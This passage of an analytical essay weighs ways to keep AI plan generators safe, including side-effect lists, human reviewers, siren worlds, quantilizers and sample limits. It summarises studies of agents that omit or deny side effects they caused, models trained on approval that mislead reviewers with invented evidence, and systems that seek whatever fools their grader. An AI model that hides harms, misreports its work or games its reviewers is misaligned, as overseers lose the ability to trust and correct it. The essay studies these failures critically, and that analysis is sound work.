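People can also revise the score as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can guarantee improvement if the score always counts whatever people currently care about most, the optimizer wastes nothing, and the world changes slowly compared with how often people check it. In the example, the hospital would reward speed until it reached five units of each, then stop. But if the optimizer may waste resources, the best guarantee comes from switching it off at once. Regular revision suits a plan that runs for a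 year, but it can't help with a design that does its damage after one upload.

### Asking for a list of side effects

Karnofsky's tool would report a plan's likely outcomes along with the plan. The selector can also ask for a list of side effects, and a developer can make the software ask every time in case users forget. Someone who knows no physics and hasn't thought of bombs could still ask, "What harm could people do if everyone had this?", and GPT-N would presumably have answered correctly.

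In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky objected to the step in which the AI reports a plan's consequences to the user. He thought "describe the consequences" sounded simple only because it was in English. A more exact version would be to "increase the correspondence between the user's belief about relevant consequences and reality", which requires somebody to define "relevant". Every plan has countless consequences, down to the position of each sheet of paper in the building, so a complete report would never end. A shorter report depends on a judgment about what people care about.

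In another discussion, Yudkowsky imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A system without the information that music is valuable may not list that loss as an effect. It might likewise propose freeing up computer storage without mentioning that this would erase everyone's music.

Critics reply that language models have largely solved this problem. Even GPT-3, a model from 2020, could identify music collections as something people value. A model trained on millions of pages about hospitals also learns that patients with diabetes need regular appointments, without anyone formally defining a relevant consequence. A researcher who mostly sides with Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-3 could handle the grandmother example, but considered this a shallow skill compared with understanding the consequences of complicated engineering.

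Both points seem right. Current models can often choose twenty important effects out of thousands, so Yudkowsky's example now counts against him. But a list can include only effects that the generator has predicted, and the generator has learned more in training about familiar harms than about the harms of a technology nobody has built.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the explanations. If someone asks a chess program why a pawn has to move, the full answer is a tree of billions of continuations. Requiring plans to be understandable also creates new problems, depending on what the system optimizes. He repeated a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system predicts that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide in despair. The prediction is accurate and the method costs nothing, so a score based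 on accuracy and cost would favor that answer. This objection applies to a generator that chooses its report for the effect on the reader, but it is much weaker if a separate system writes the list and gains nothing from the choice of plan.

### What models mention without being asked

The fusion scenario assumes that GPT-N's output omits a danger it could have described. Several recent tests are relevant to whether real models do this, although most examine agents' reports of what they have just done rather than their predictions of what a plan would do.

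*OOD-MMSafe* (2026) comes closer to the selector's situation. It tests models on requests about images where the danger lies in what the image shows, not in what the user wants. Without a hint to look for hazards, Gemini 3 Pro completely missed them in 29.7 percent of cases, and Qwen3VL-32B, a model with freely available weights, in 51 percent. A model could have missed a hazard because it didn't know about the danger or because it didn't connect the danger with the request.

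An agent that knows about a side effect doesn't always report it. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a routine data task in a folder containing a file that could start an unwanted program in the background. Agents noted the file's side effect in 52 of 90 trials. The program ran in 62 trials, and in 49 of those the final report didn't mention the problem. Three reports denied that the program had run, including one from a trial where the logs showed it running 19 times.

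Sometimes a model apparently doesn't recognize that its action has a side effect. *AgentTell* (2026) studied web-browsing agents that reveal private facts about a user through the pages they open. In one case, Claude opened a guide for Premium subscribers and told the user that it hadn't shared the user's plan with the website, although the website could see which guide it had opened. Of the 4,663 sessions that leaked information in this way, 34.5 percent ended with an assurance that nothing private had been revealed. A user who asked about side effects might well have received the same assurance.

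*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined reports of agents damaging people's files. In the cases where the agent's reaction was known, 68 percent of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and 21 percent recognized the harm and apologized. Most users noticed the damage immediately, but people rarely report damage they haven't noticed, so the real share of unnoticed harm is probably higher than in these reports.

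Asking does help. According to Redwood Research, Claude Opus 4.5 often stopped before finishing a large task and claimed to be done, but when asked whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. Much as in the fusion scenario, the information was available to anyone who thought to ask for it. But Redwood also found that AI reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating unless someone told them to look for it and named the type. A general question about side effects may therefore reveal less than a specific one, which leaves Wentworth's problem of knowing what to ask.

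A more thorough method is to have the system work through the consequences step by step. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, had a language model predict what might follow from a piece of advice, then what might follow from that, and rate each event's likelihood and severity. The model then described how the most serious events would affect particular groups of people and revised the advice accordingly. For the hospital plan, one such group might be patients who already have a diagnosis. On 100 harmless-looking requests whose answers could cause indirect harm, the method improved results by more than 20 percent.

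That is encouraging, especially because the models were small by current standards. But another language model wrote the 100 requests and a person checked them, so the test favors harms that a language model can think of. The test doesn't measure how often the method would find a danger like the one in the fusion design.

Asking for a list works best when the harm is familiar, the generator has predicted it and nothing rewards leaving it out. Even then, if the search is strong, most of the plans that pass this check can be harmful. Suppose the generator lists serious harms 90 percent of the time, and the chief operating officer discards every plan with one on its list. If half of the high-scoring plans are harmful, about 9 percent of those that remain will be. If the search is so strong that 99 percent of the high-scoring plans are harmful, about 91 percent of those that remain will be.

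## How much a human reviewer filters out

Besides asking for a list of side effects, the chief operating officer can check the plan's figures, show it to a diabetes nurse and compare it with earlier attempts to cut waiting times. According to Premise 5, people still can't reliably tell the harmful plans from the others. How reliable they need to be depends on how many of the generator's proposals are harmful, as with the list of side effects.

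### One reviewer and two generators

An excellent reviewer, who rejects 99 percent of dangerous plans and only 10 percent of safe ones, can still approve more dangerous plans than safe ones. Suppose the generator searches hard for ways to reach a difficult goal, and 99 percent of its proposals are dangerous. Out of 10,000 proposals, 9,900 are dangerous, and the reviewer approves 99 of them. The other 100 are safe, and the reviewer approves 90. About 52 percent of the approved plans (99 of 189) are therefore dangerous, and the reviewer has read about 111 plans for each safe one approved.

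If 1 percent of a generator's proposals are dangerous, 10,000 proposals include 100 dangerous plans and 9,900 safe ones. The same reviewer approves 1 of the dangerous plans and 8,910 of the safe ones, so about one approved plan in 9,000 is dangerous.

In general, let *d* be the share of proposals that are dangerous, *m* the share of dangerous plans that the reviewer approves, and *a* the share of safe plans that the reviewer approves. The odds that an approved plan is dangerous are

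*d*/(1 − *d*) × *m*/*a*.

For this reviewer, *m* is 0.01 and *a* is 0.9, so the review divides the odds by 90 whatever the generator proposes.

| Dangerous share of proposals | Dangerous share of approved plans | Plans read per safe plan approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.1% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 9.1% | 11 |
| 99% | 52% | 111 |
| 99.9% | 92% | 1,111 |

The review divides the odds that a plan is dangerous by 90, but the safety of the approved plans also depends on the generator. With the safer generator, at the top of the table, the review cuts the share of dangerous plans by 99 percent. With the more dangerous one, at the bottom, it cuts the share by 47 percent, and a hospital that carries out an approved plan is still more likely than not to cause serious harm.

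In the invented figures, competent human planners caused serious harm 5 times in a thousand. With this reviewer, approved plans are that safe only if fewer than about 31 percent of the proposals are dangerous. If 99 percent are dangerous, the reviewer could miss only about one dangerous plan in 22,000 to meet the same standard.

In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Arnold raises two doubts about a researcher who intends to inspect plans and discard the unfriendly ones: whether the researcher can tell which plans are unfriendly, and how many the researcher will have to read before reaching a good one. The last two columns of the table correspond to these doubts. At ten hours a plan, reading 111 plans takes more than half a working year. If only one plan in a billion were acceptable, as in the example with 30 extra bits, this reviewer would approve about 11 million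 dangerous plans for every safe one.

A second reviewer of the same quality helps a lot if the two make their mistakes independently. In the 99 percent case, only about 1 percent of the plans both approve would be dangerous. But two managers from the same hospital probably overlook many of the same things. If the second manager misses half of the dangerous plans the first one missed, 38 percent of the plans they both approve will be dangerous.

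The reviewer can also judge a generator by how often they reject its proposals. This reviewer would reject about 98 percent of the first generator's proposals and 11 percent of the second's. A chief operating officer who has rejected fifty plans in a row as dangerous should therefore be suspicious of the fifty-first, even if it looks fine.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

All these figures assume that the reviewer misses 1 percent of dangerous plans, no matter how the generator picks them. Arnold wasn't sure that training a generator to produce only reasonable-looking plans would help, because the generator might learn to produce dangerous plans that look reasonable.

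Suppose one plan in 10,000 is both dangerous and irresistible to a particular reviewer, and the generator shows whichever plan the reviewer would like best. If the generator compares 10 plans, the chance that it finds such a plan is 0.1 percent. If it compares 10,000, the chance is 63 percent, and with 100,000 it is above 99.99 percent. With the same judgment, a reviewer who would approve such a plan only once in 10,000 random draws would approve one nearly every time a strong search selects the plan.

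In Armstrong's thought experiment about this problem, an evil superintelligence designs possible futures, and people inspect them and approve the ones they like. The AI has to be honest about everything else, so it can do harm only by choosing which futures to show. It designs a siren world, a future that looks irresistible but contains enormous suffering where nobody will look.

Armstrong describes how such a world might win over a thoughtful inspector. At first the world seems complicated and rather frightening, with a hint of something more. The longer the inspector studies it, the more it seems to confirm and deepen their own ideas about a good life, and every doubt leads to a satisfying answer. The AI can do this because any inspection, however clever, is far simpler than a whole future, so the future can contain many horrors that the inspection doesn't cover.

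The argument works without the evil AI. Any siren world it could design is already one of the possible futures, so a search through all of them for the one that does best on inspection could find it even if nobody intended harm.

Armstrong allows that good futures may outnumber the fakes, since a fake needs both the suffering and some way to conceal it, but thinks that a third kind of future, the marketing world, would rank above both. Everything in a marketing world serves to impress the inspector. It needn't conceal anything evil, though it may be terrible in other respects. Armstrong imagines two superintelligences competing for the highest score on an outside observer's measure of happiness. One looks after people who are independently happy, and the other controls humanlike puppets that can display any feeling on demand. The puppets would probably score higher, because truly happy people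 don't spend all their time displaying their happiness.

The obvious response is to inspect more carefully. Suppose people first read a summary of each future, then run automated checks on it and finally look at it themselves. If the search ranks futures by how well they do on all three, Armstrong points out, it will find the future that best passes the summary, the checks and the inspection. Each new check changes which future wins, but the winner is still whatever does best on the checks. (His own remedy is to search less.)

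A human reviewer gives less protection when the reviewer's verdicts affect the search for a plan. Suppose a hospital's AI selects plans for the chief operating officer's approval, and a diabetes nurse then reads the chosen plan. If the nurse's opinion affects neither the score nor any later training, the nurse should catch about as many harmful plans as usual, unless whatever misled the chief operating officer also misleads nurses. But if the hospital sends every rejected plan back for revision until the nurse approves one, it is also selecting plans for the nurse's approval. If the nurse misses 1 percent of dangerous plans and judges 100 dangerous revisions independently, there is a 63 percent chance that the nurse will approve at least one.

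### Turner's two children

Turner argues that nobody should build an AI whose main aim is to find plans that a grader rates highly, even if the grader is very good. He compares a child who has come to care about working hard and behaving well with one who cares about doing whatever his mother would *evaluate* as working hard and behaving well.

At first the two children act alike. But the second child learns that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and that, without realizing it, she rates plans more highly when they involve spending time near the teacher. He does a little less schoolwork and spends more time near the gym. If he became superintelligent, he would look for an argument, or even a meaningless string of symbols, that would make her give him the highest possible rating whatever he did at school. The first child has no reason to look for one.

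This happens because of the *optimizer's curse*. Anyone who compares several imperfect estimates and takes the highest will tend to pick one that is too high, and the error is likely to grow with the number of options. The harm is slight for a person choosing among three research projects, but Turner expects the errors to dominate when a system searches an enormous range of plans. He thinks this would happen even with simple goals such as planting flowers or petting dogs, because the errors come from how the plans are graded, not from the goal.

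Turner objects to systems that pursue the grade itself, not to all grading of plans. A generator that ranks hospital plans by predicted waiting times isn't such a system, though it may well pick a plan whose waiting times it has underestimated.

In the comments, Rohin Shah replied that a grader can consider whether it is being tricked. If it gives low ratings to plans when it can tell they would trick or replace it, the arrangement might work. The grader would only have to be good enough that this particular system couldn't exploit its remaining errors. Shah also doubted that the first child was a safer model to copy. A mother who tries to teach her son to value hard work might accidentally teach him to value difficult tasks, so that he enrolls in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

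Turner answered that the two kinds of system would come up with different plans. Training that rewards a system for high grades would teach it to think of plans like "study how the grader works". A system that had come to value the result itself might happen to think of a plan that fools the grader, but wouldn't have learned to look for one.

Shah is right that a grader doesn't have to take every plan at face value. An officer who knows that a plan came first out of 10,000 can treat its high figures as partly luck and discount them. "The Optimizer's Curse" proposes a mathematical version of this, in which very high estimates deserve the most skepticism. But the officer has to know roughly how large the errors can get, and a strong enough search will find plans with larger errors than the officer expects. So Shah's reply works best when the generator is not much better at planning than the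 officer, or knows little about how the officer judges plans.

### Training models on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known experiment on this question. It studied what happens when developers train a model to win approval. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers usually collect people's ratings, train one model to predict them, and then reward another model for output that the first one predicts people will like.

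The researchers used two small models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a reward based on people's judgments of similar arguments and once with one based on general chatbot preferences. The other model wrote programs. They didn't have enough human ratings of programs, so they imitated a hurried reviewer by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

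Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged output from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Training | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
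| Answers, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers and programs were hardly more correct after training than before. The first model now defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, including made-up statistics. The second wrote programs that were harder to read and often passed all the tests the students thought of while failing others. In one example, the program written after training passed 26.8 percent of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the one written before, but the students found the fault more easily in the earlier program.

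The students spent slightly longer on the later programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. When the researchers rewarded a model for real correctness instead, its mistakes misled people far less often.

But the training may have been faulty. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the setup unrealistic and very easy for a model to exploit. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

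The problems that Chandna and colleagues describe make the experiment poor evidence about what ordinary training does to a model. It is better evidence about reviewers, because those problems are in the training and not in the judging. Whatever made the answers misleading, the people who judged them accepted many more wrong ones than before, so a reviewer's miss rate depends on more than the reviewer.

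The miss rates were also very high even before training. If these reviewers had accepted 90 percent of correct answers, their review in the first setup would have divided the odds of a wrong answer by about 2.2 before training and 1.4 afterward, compared with 90 for the imaginary reviewer. A hospital board with a month would surely do better than someone with three minutes, but these questions had known right answers, and hospital plans do not.

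Later evidence that training can lead a model to please its grader, such as the experiment on versions of o3, mainly involves automated graders. It is therefore better evidence about the generator's motives than about how often its output would fool people.

### Six everyday plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested reviewers on plans instead of answers. Its 248 participants used an assistant based on GPT-3.5, already an old model, which wrote plans for six everyday tasks and then carried them out in a simulation. The plans were flawed for three of the tasks (exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a television repair) and correct for the other three (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan).

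About half of the participants could edit the plans, and the others had to accept them as written. In both groups, some participants supervised each action as the assistant carried out the plan, and some did not. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to give the correct result.

Among those who couldn't edit, about 87 percent on average trusted the flawed plans, and about 87 percent trusted the correct ones. In the formula above, *m* therefore equals *a*, so these reviewers filtered out nothing, and the odds that a trusted plan has a flaw are the same as for any other plan.

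Participants who trusted a flawed plan weren't always making a mistake, because the assistant still got the credit card task right in 78 percent of fully automatic runs. Their failure was clearer on the currency task, where at least 80 percent trusted a plan that put two transactions into one step. A tutorial had told them that each step could produce only one action, and without edits to the plan, the assistant never completed both transactions.

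Editing raised the success rate in that case from zero to between 10 and 13 percent. But people also edited plans that had nothing wrong with them. The alarm plan worked in 89 to 95 percent of cases when nobody could edit it and in 75 to 82 percent when people could. Across all six tasks, editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, and participants found it more mentally demanding and frustrating.

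Supervising the assistant's actions was sometimes more useful than reading its plan. The plan for the Japan trip was correct, but the assistant then tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reading the plan couldn't have revealed this mistake, because it came later. On this task, the assistant succeeded only 6 percent of the time when it worked alone, and about 23 percent when people supervised each action. Across all the tasks, people who could both edit the plan and supervise the actions got the right result 56 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent when the assistant worked alone.

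The participants in He and colleagues' study were online workers, not experts, and had little to lose. They earned a modest hourly wage plus a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. But experts also have trouble improving drafts, as the physicians who edited g-AMIE's diagnoses did. The flaws in the study's plans were accidental errors by a weak model, and nothing had been done to hide them. Participants in this experiment and the one on approval weren't asked to look for danger, so the results don't show how often a careful expert would miss it. They do suggest that a miss rate of 1 percent is very optimistic for ordinary users.

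### Is it easier to check a plan than to write one?

In a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky argued that people couldn't check the plans that matter most. He reasoned that the results of an AI's output depend on the real world, which people only partly understand, so they can't tell by inspecting the output whether the results will be good.

Yudkowsky was thinking of *pivotal acts*, his term for world-saving feats that he assumes will require powerful AI. If people already knew how to perform one, they could do it without the AI. So he argued that the AI's plan must rely on things people don't know, which means they can't use their own knowledge to predict its results. He compared this to showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. Even if the design were complete and accurate, they wouldn't understand why cold air comes out,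 because they don't know the physics.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that this was "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience of research and development, checking work is far easier than producing it in almost every field. He gave examples in a later discussion. A mediocre computer scientist can recognize an important new idea without being able to think of one. It is much easier to confirm that general relativity explains the existing observations than to invent it. Someone who could never design a graphics chip can find out whether one works by running programs on it.

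Wentworth thinks his disagreements with Christiano about AI come mainly from different views on how easy it is to check solutions. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, his best guess is that Christiano considers checking generally easy, though one reader objected that this describes Christiano's views badly. Wentworth argues that in most fields the hard part is knowing which questions to ask, and that a reviewer needs expertise for this just as much as the person doing the work does. Someone who isn't a programmer can see that an app runs, but wouldn't think to ask whether another programmer could maintain it.

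Another critic gave the example of paying a contractor to write part of an app. The customer has to check that the code does what it should and that it has no security holes. Anyone can test whether the code works by using the app. Checking for security holes is much harder, because the app can work well for years before an attacker finds one.

A plan's safety can be hard to check even when it is easy to check that the plan would achieve its goal, and this difference explains a good deal of the dispute. Most of Christiano's examples are about whether something works, but a reviewer of dangerous plans needs to know what else it does. In the fusion scenario, the user could confirm on the first afternoon that the generator produced power, and still learn nothing about bombs. In the hospital, success is a single number, the median wait, while the possible side effects include anything that could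 happen to any patient.

Many of Christiano's examples also depend on being able to try something out before deciding whether to use it. A person can run a suspicious chip on a spare computer and throw it away, but trying out a plan that releases a pathogen would already release the pathogen.

Deception makes checking even harder. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and other mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the error. Kempe had made an honest mistake, and someone trying to hide an error could presumably make it harder to find. Christiano thought people could design useless hardware that seems useful, but that this would be much harder than designing useful hardware. He also thought it would be easier to recognize a good argument that the fake was useless than to design the fake. That seems plausible, but somebody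 first has to come up with the argument and show it to the reviewer.

Christiano is right about plans that people can test on a small scale and whose harm would appear soon and be reversible. The hospital could run evening clinics at one site for two months and count both new patients and follow-up visits. The chief operating officer needs to choose sensible things to count and stop the trial if the numbers look bad, but doesn't need to predict everything that might go wrong. Most plans that a hospital, a business or a city council would ask for are of this kind, or can at least start that way.

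Yudkowsky is right that people can't check plans that they can carry out only once and that depend on mechanisms they don't understand, such as the DNA sequences in his conversation with Ngo. But he goes too far in concluding that people can't check any decisive plan. They may have missed a plan because there were too many possibilities to search, not because it depends on unknown science. Someone who could never have found the best of a million staff rotas can still check whether a given rota leaves a ward without a nurse. Computers can also check some outputs for people, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

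Many plans fall between these cases, and the reviewer understands only some of their steps. It is often easier to produce something safe than to check whether an arbitrary thing is safe. For example, it is easy to write a short program that is sure to finish, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it will finish. A reviewer can therefore require plans made entirely of steps that people understand, and reject all others without trying to judge them.

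Suppose that under this rule the reviewer approves only 0.1 percent of dangerous plans, but also only 40 percent of safe ones. If 99 percent of proposals are dangerous, about 20 percent of approved plans will be dangerous instead of 52 percent, but the reviewer will have to review 250 proposals instead of 111 for each safe one approved. Most of the extra rejections should be quick, since the reviewer can stop at the first step that nobody can explain. But the rule also rejects safe plans that work for reasons people haven't discovered yet, and those may be the ones the hospital most needed a machine for.

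## Keeping the generator close to plans a person might write

Developers can limit the search so that it finds fewer dangerous plans, instead of asking reviewers to catch more of them. Armstrong recommended this for siren worlds, futures that look irresistible to an inspector but contain hidden suffering. A search picks a siren world because it looks better than every other future, so a search that doesn't have to return the best-looking future should rarely pick one.

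### Armstrong's smaller searches

Armstrong suggested setting a standard, such as "that's really great", and choosing at random among the futures that meet it. Siren worlds would meet it too, but he expected ordinary good futures to far outnumber them. He also suggested drawing a limited number of futures at random and taking the best of those. A reader proposed inspecting futures one at a time and stopping at the first that passes, and Armstrong agreed that this was better than limiting the number drawn.

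In the comments, he gave a numerical example in which one future in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable, one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren world, and the search always picks a siren world if it finds one.

| Futures searched | Chance of finding an acceptable one | Chance of finding a siren world |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹⁹ | 9.5% | 1 in 10²¹ |
| 10¹⁰¹ | 99.995% | 1 in 10¹⁹ |
| 10¹¹⁹ | almost 100% | 9.5% |
| 10¹²¹ | almost 100% | 99.995% |

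Armstrong recommended searching 10¹⁰¹ or 10¹⁰² futures, which is enough to find an acceptable one but far too few to find a siren world. Stopping at the first future that passes does slightly better, with a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of a siren world, and doesn't require deciding in advance how many to search.

But a safe range of search sizes may not exist. If siren worlds were more common than acceptable futures, the last two columns would swap, and any search large enough to find an acceptable future would almost certainly find a siren world first. The range can also be narrow. Suppose one hospital plan in 100 is acceptable, and one in 10,000 is dangerous but irresistible to the chief operating officer. Comparing 500 plans gives a 99.3 percent chance of finding an acceptable one and a 4.9 percent chance of finding a dangerous one, which the officer would then choose. Nobody knows the real rates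 for hospital plans, let alone for futures.

Another reader doubted that searching harder was harmful at all, arguing that if how good a future looks were unrelated to how good it is, the best-looking future would on average be as good as one picked at random. That inference is correct, so Armstrong's argument works only if looking good and being good conflict among the best-looking futures, as speed and care do in the hospital with ten units of staff time.

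Armstrong also proposed considering only realistic futures, such as the approximately 33 million that could follow from 25 yes-or-no decisions people face. A set that small is unlikely to include a siren world. The reader who had doubted the argument noticed that human values also influence which futures the search considers before anyone inspects them, because realistic futures are mostly ones that people would try to bring about.

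### Why "good enough" is not enough

*Satisficing* means accepting any option that meets a standard. Arbital's *Mild optimization* explains why satisficing alone doesn't make a powerful AI safe, using the task of painting one car pink. Suppose the AI may carry out any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success. This rule permits a modest plan but doesn't favor it over others that also qualify, such as using a whole country's factories to reach 99.999999 percent or building a second AI that maximizes the chance of a pink car.

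Limiting the goal doesn't help if the AI still maximizes its chance of achieving it. An AI whose goal is to paint one car gains nothing by painting a second, but it can always take another precaution to make success slightly more certain.

Safety then depends on how the system chooses among the plans that are good enough. Armstrong suggests choosing at random, but the likely outcome depends on how much weight each plan gets. If the generator gives every possible sequence of actions the same weight, strange plans may greatly outnumber the ones a person would consider.

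### Sampling from the best hundredth

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer* in the 2016 paper *Quantilizers: A safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization*. It starts from a *base distribution*, which gives each plan a probability, such as how likely a person is to write it. The quantilizer ranks these plans by score and samples from the best fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities. With *q* = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer restricted to plans a person might write.

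Suppose hospital managers would write only four plans, and *q* is 0.2.

| Plan, from highest score to lowest | Base distribution | Quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every follow-up slot to new patients | 1% | 5% | 100% |
| Open evening clinics and text reminders to patients | 9% | 45% | 0% |
| Open evening clinics | 15% | 50% | 0% |
| Text reminders to patients | 75% | 0% | 0% |

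The first two plans make up 10 percent of the base distribution, so the best fifth also includes two thirds of the third plan's 15 percent. The quantilizer chooses each plan with probability equal to its share of this fifth. The harmful plan is five times as likely to be chosen as under the base distribution, while a maximizer would choose it every time.

This limit holds for any set of plans. Let *γ*(*a*) be the probability of plan *a* under the base distribution, and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. A plan that falls entirely within the best fraction has *Q*(*a*) = *γ*(*a*)/*q*. A plan that falls partly within it, like the evening clinics, has less than that, and every other plan has zero. So for every plan,

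*Q*(*a*) ≤ *γ*(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that plan *a* would do, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *γ*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the base distribution. Expected harm therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/*q*. If a plan from the base distribution leads to disaster one time in a million, a plan from a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 does so at most one time in 10,000.

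The proof doesn't depend on the details of *c*, so the bound holds even for harms that nobody has thought of, which a list of side effects would miss. It also holds if the score is badly wrong. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a system that lowers cancer rates by making some other fatal illness more common. If people would hardly ever propose this, a quantilizer will rarely propose it either, however highly it scores.

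The quantilizer also achieves the highest average score of any method with this guarantee. If a method makes a particular plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, and that plan is the only harmful one, expected harm rises by a factor of more than 1/*q*. To stay within the limit for every possible harm, a method must therefore keep each plan's probability at or below *γ*(*a*)/*q*. Under that cap, a method maximizes its average score by giving the highest-scoring plans as much probability as allowed, as a quantilizer does.

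### How small should *q* be?

A smaller *q* gives higher-scoring plans but a weaker guarantee. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) divides a plan's true value into its score and a part that the score omits. If the omitted part is never positive and averages −*k* under the base distribution, the quantilizer's average true value is at least its average score minus *k*/*q*.

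Suppose a typical manager's plan cuts waiting times by 5 days, and each tenfold reduction in *q* cuts them by another 10 days. Suppose also that the hidden harms of a manager's plan are, on average, as bad as 0.05 days of extra waiting.

| *q* | Average cut, in days | Most hidden harm possible | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 0.5 | 14.5 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
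| 0.001 | 35 | 50 | −15 |

A *q* of about 0.01 gives the best guarantee. In the last row, this evidence can't rule out a loss, although the plans that score best may be harmless. Choosing *q* sensibly requires an estimate of *k*, and people are bad at estimating harms they haven't noticed.

The condition that the hidden part is never positive matters too. Suppose half of managers' plans have a hidden benefit worth 100 days and the other half have a hidden harm of the same size. These cancel out on average, so managers do no net damage. But a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 might select only from the harmful half. This doubles the average harm, which the bound allows, and removes the benefits that offset it. MIRI's announcement mentions this weakness, noting that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

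Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that this assumption fits a fully general, autonomous task, because even ordinary actions can have enormous distant effects. A plan for one hospital seems closer to the case that suits quantilizers, although a plan that happens to train a brilliant researcher could have a hidden benefit larger than any the score measures.

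### Choosing among *k* samples

A similar bound applies to human choice. Suppose a generator draws *k* plans independently from the base distribution and the chief operating officer picks one. The officer can pick plan *a* only if it is among the *k*. Each draw has probability *γ*(*a*) of producing *a*, so the chance that at least one does is at most *kγ*(*a*). However badly the officer chooses, no plan is more than *k* times as likely to be picked as it is to be drawn once from the base distribution.

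The same reasoning applies to expected harm. The chosen plan can't do more harm than all *k* plans would do together, and that total is on average *k* times the average harm of a single sampled plan. If one plan in a million is disastrous, choosing among five samples leads to disaster at most five times in a million.

This bound holds even if the officer's miss rate is 100 percent, so the officer could be careless, bribed or completely taken in by a persuasive plan. An officer who chooses well can keep the risk far below the bound, and one who chooses at random leaves it at one in a million.

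The bound holds only if the officer uses a plan as written and *k* counts every plan the generator has offered. If the officer rejects five plans and asks for five more, *k* is 10, and after a hundred rounds it is 500. If the officer combines two plans or rewrites one, the result can be a plan that the generator would almost never have written, so the bound no longer covers it. The new plan may well be better, but that depends on the officer's own judgment.

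The bound depends on how many candidates the generator searches, not how many it shows. Suppose it compares 10¹² plans and shows the officer the best five. The bound then allows a one-in-a-million disaster to become 10¹² times as likely, which gives no guarantee, since no probability can exceed 1. About a million of the candidates would be disastrous. If disastrous plans score highest, all five on the list will be disastrous, but if scores are unrelated to danger, the five are as safe as five picked at random. The officer can't tell from the length of the list which case applies.

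The two limits can be combined. If each of the five plans is the best of 100 separate samples, the generator has drawn 500 plans, and the risk of disaster is at most one in 2,000. Showing five outputs of a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 gives the same bound, because 5/0.01 is also 500.

Taking the best of *N* samples is a practical substitute for a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*N*, as *Explained simply quantilizers* points out. Both make a plan at most *N* times as likely as it would be in a single sample, and taking the best of *N* requires only a way to draw samples and score them. A developer who wants *q* to be one in a million needs about a million samples for each plan.

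Counting samples is harder with current language models, because they have often done much of their searching before they write anything. Reinforcement learning is a search, and a model trained with it no longer samples from the distribution it learned by imitating people. A model that generates and discards several ideas before it answers is also searching. The bound still holds for *k* samples from such a model, but only relative to the model's own rate of harm. If the model produces disastrous plans half the time, limiting it to five samples offers little protection.

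### Why a limit on average change is weaker

Developers who train language models on human approval often use a different limit. They add a penalty that discourages the model from moving too far from its starting point, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If *P*(*a*) is the trained model's probability of writing plan *a*, the divergence is

KL = Σ *P*(*a*) ln(*P*(*a*)/*γ*(*a*)).

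For each plan, the logarithm measures how much more likely the plan has become. The divergence, measured in nats, is the average of these logarithms over the plans the trained model writes. It is zero when the two distributions are the same.

A limit on how much more likely any plan can become also limits the divergence, which is the average change in log probability. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 makes no plan more than 100 times as likely, so its divergence is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Choosing the best of *N* samples gives a divergence of ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N* if no plans tie, or about 3.6 nats for *N* = 100.

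The reverse isn't true. Suppose a model may use up to 3.6 nats in any way it likes. It could raise the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster to 30 percent and leave the relative odds of all other plans unchanged. The divergence would be

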